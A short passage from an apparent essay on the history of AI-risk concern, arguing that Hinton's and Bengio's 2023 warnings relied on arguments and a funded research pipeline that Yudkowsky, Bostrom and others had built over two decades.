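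Progress in AI explains less well what people came to worry about. ChatGPT could have led to a debate entirely about jobs, cheating and misinformation, and for many people it did. LeCun watched the same advances as Hinton and was not alarmed. When Hinton and Bengio wanted to explain how a capable machine might become dangerous, they could draw on arguments that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had spent two decades developing, with money from donors and, in Bostrom's case, a post at Oxford. Bengio might have worked out the same argument himself, as Wiener largely had in 1960. But in 2023 trained researchers were also ready to join government institutes within months, and they were available only because somebody had started paying for research jobs years earlier.
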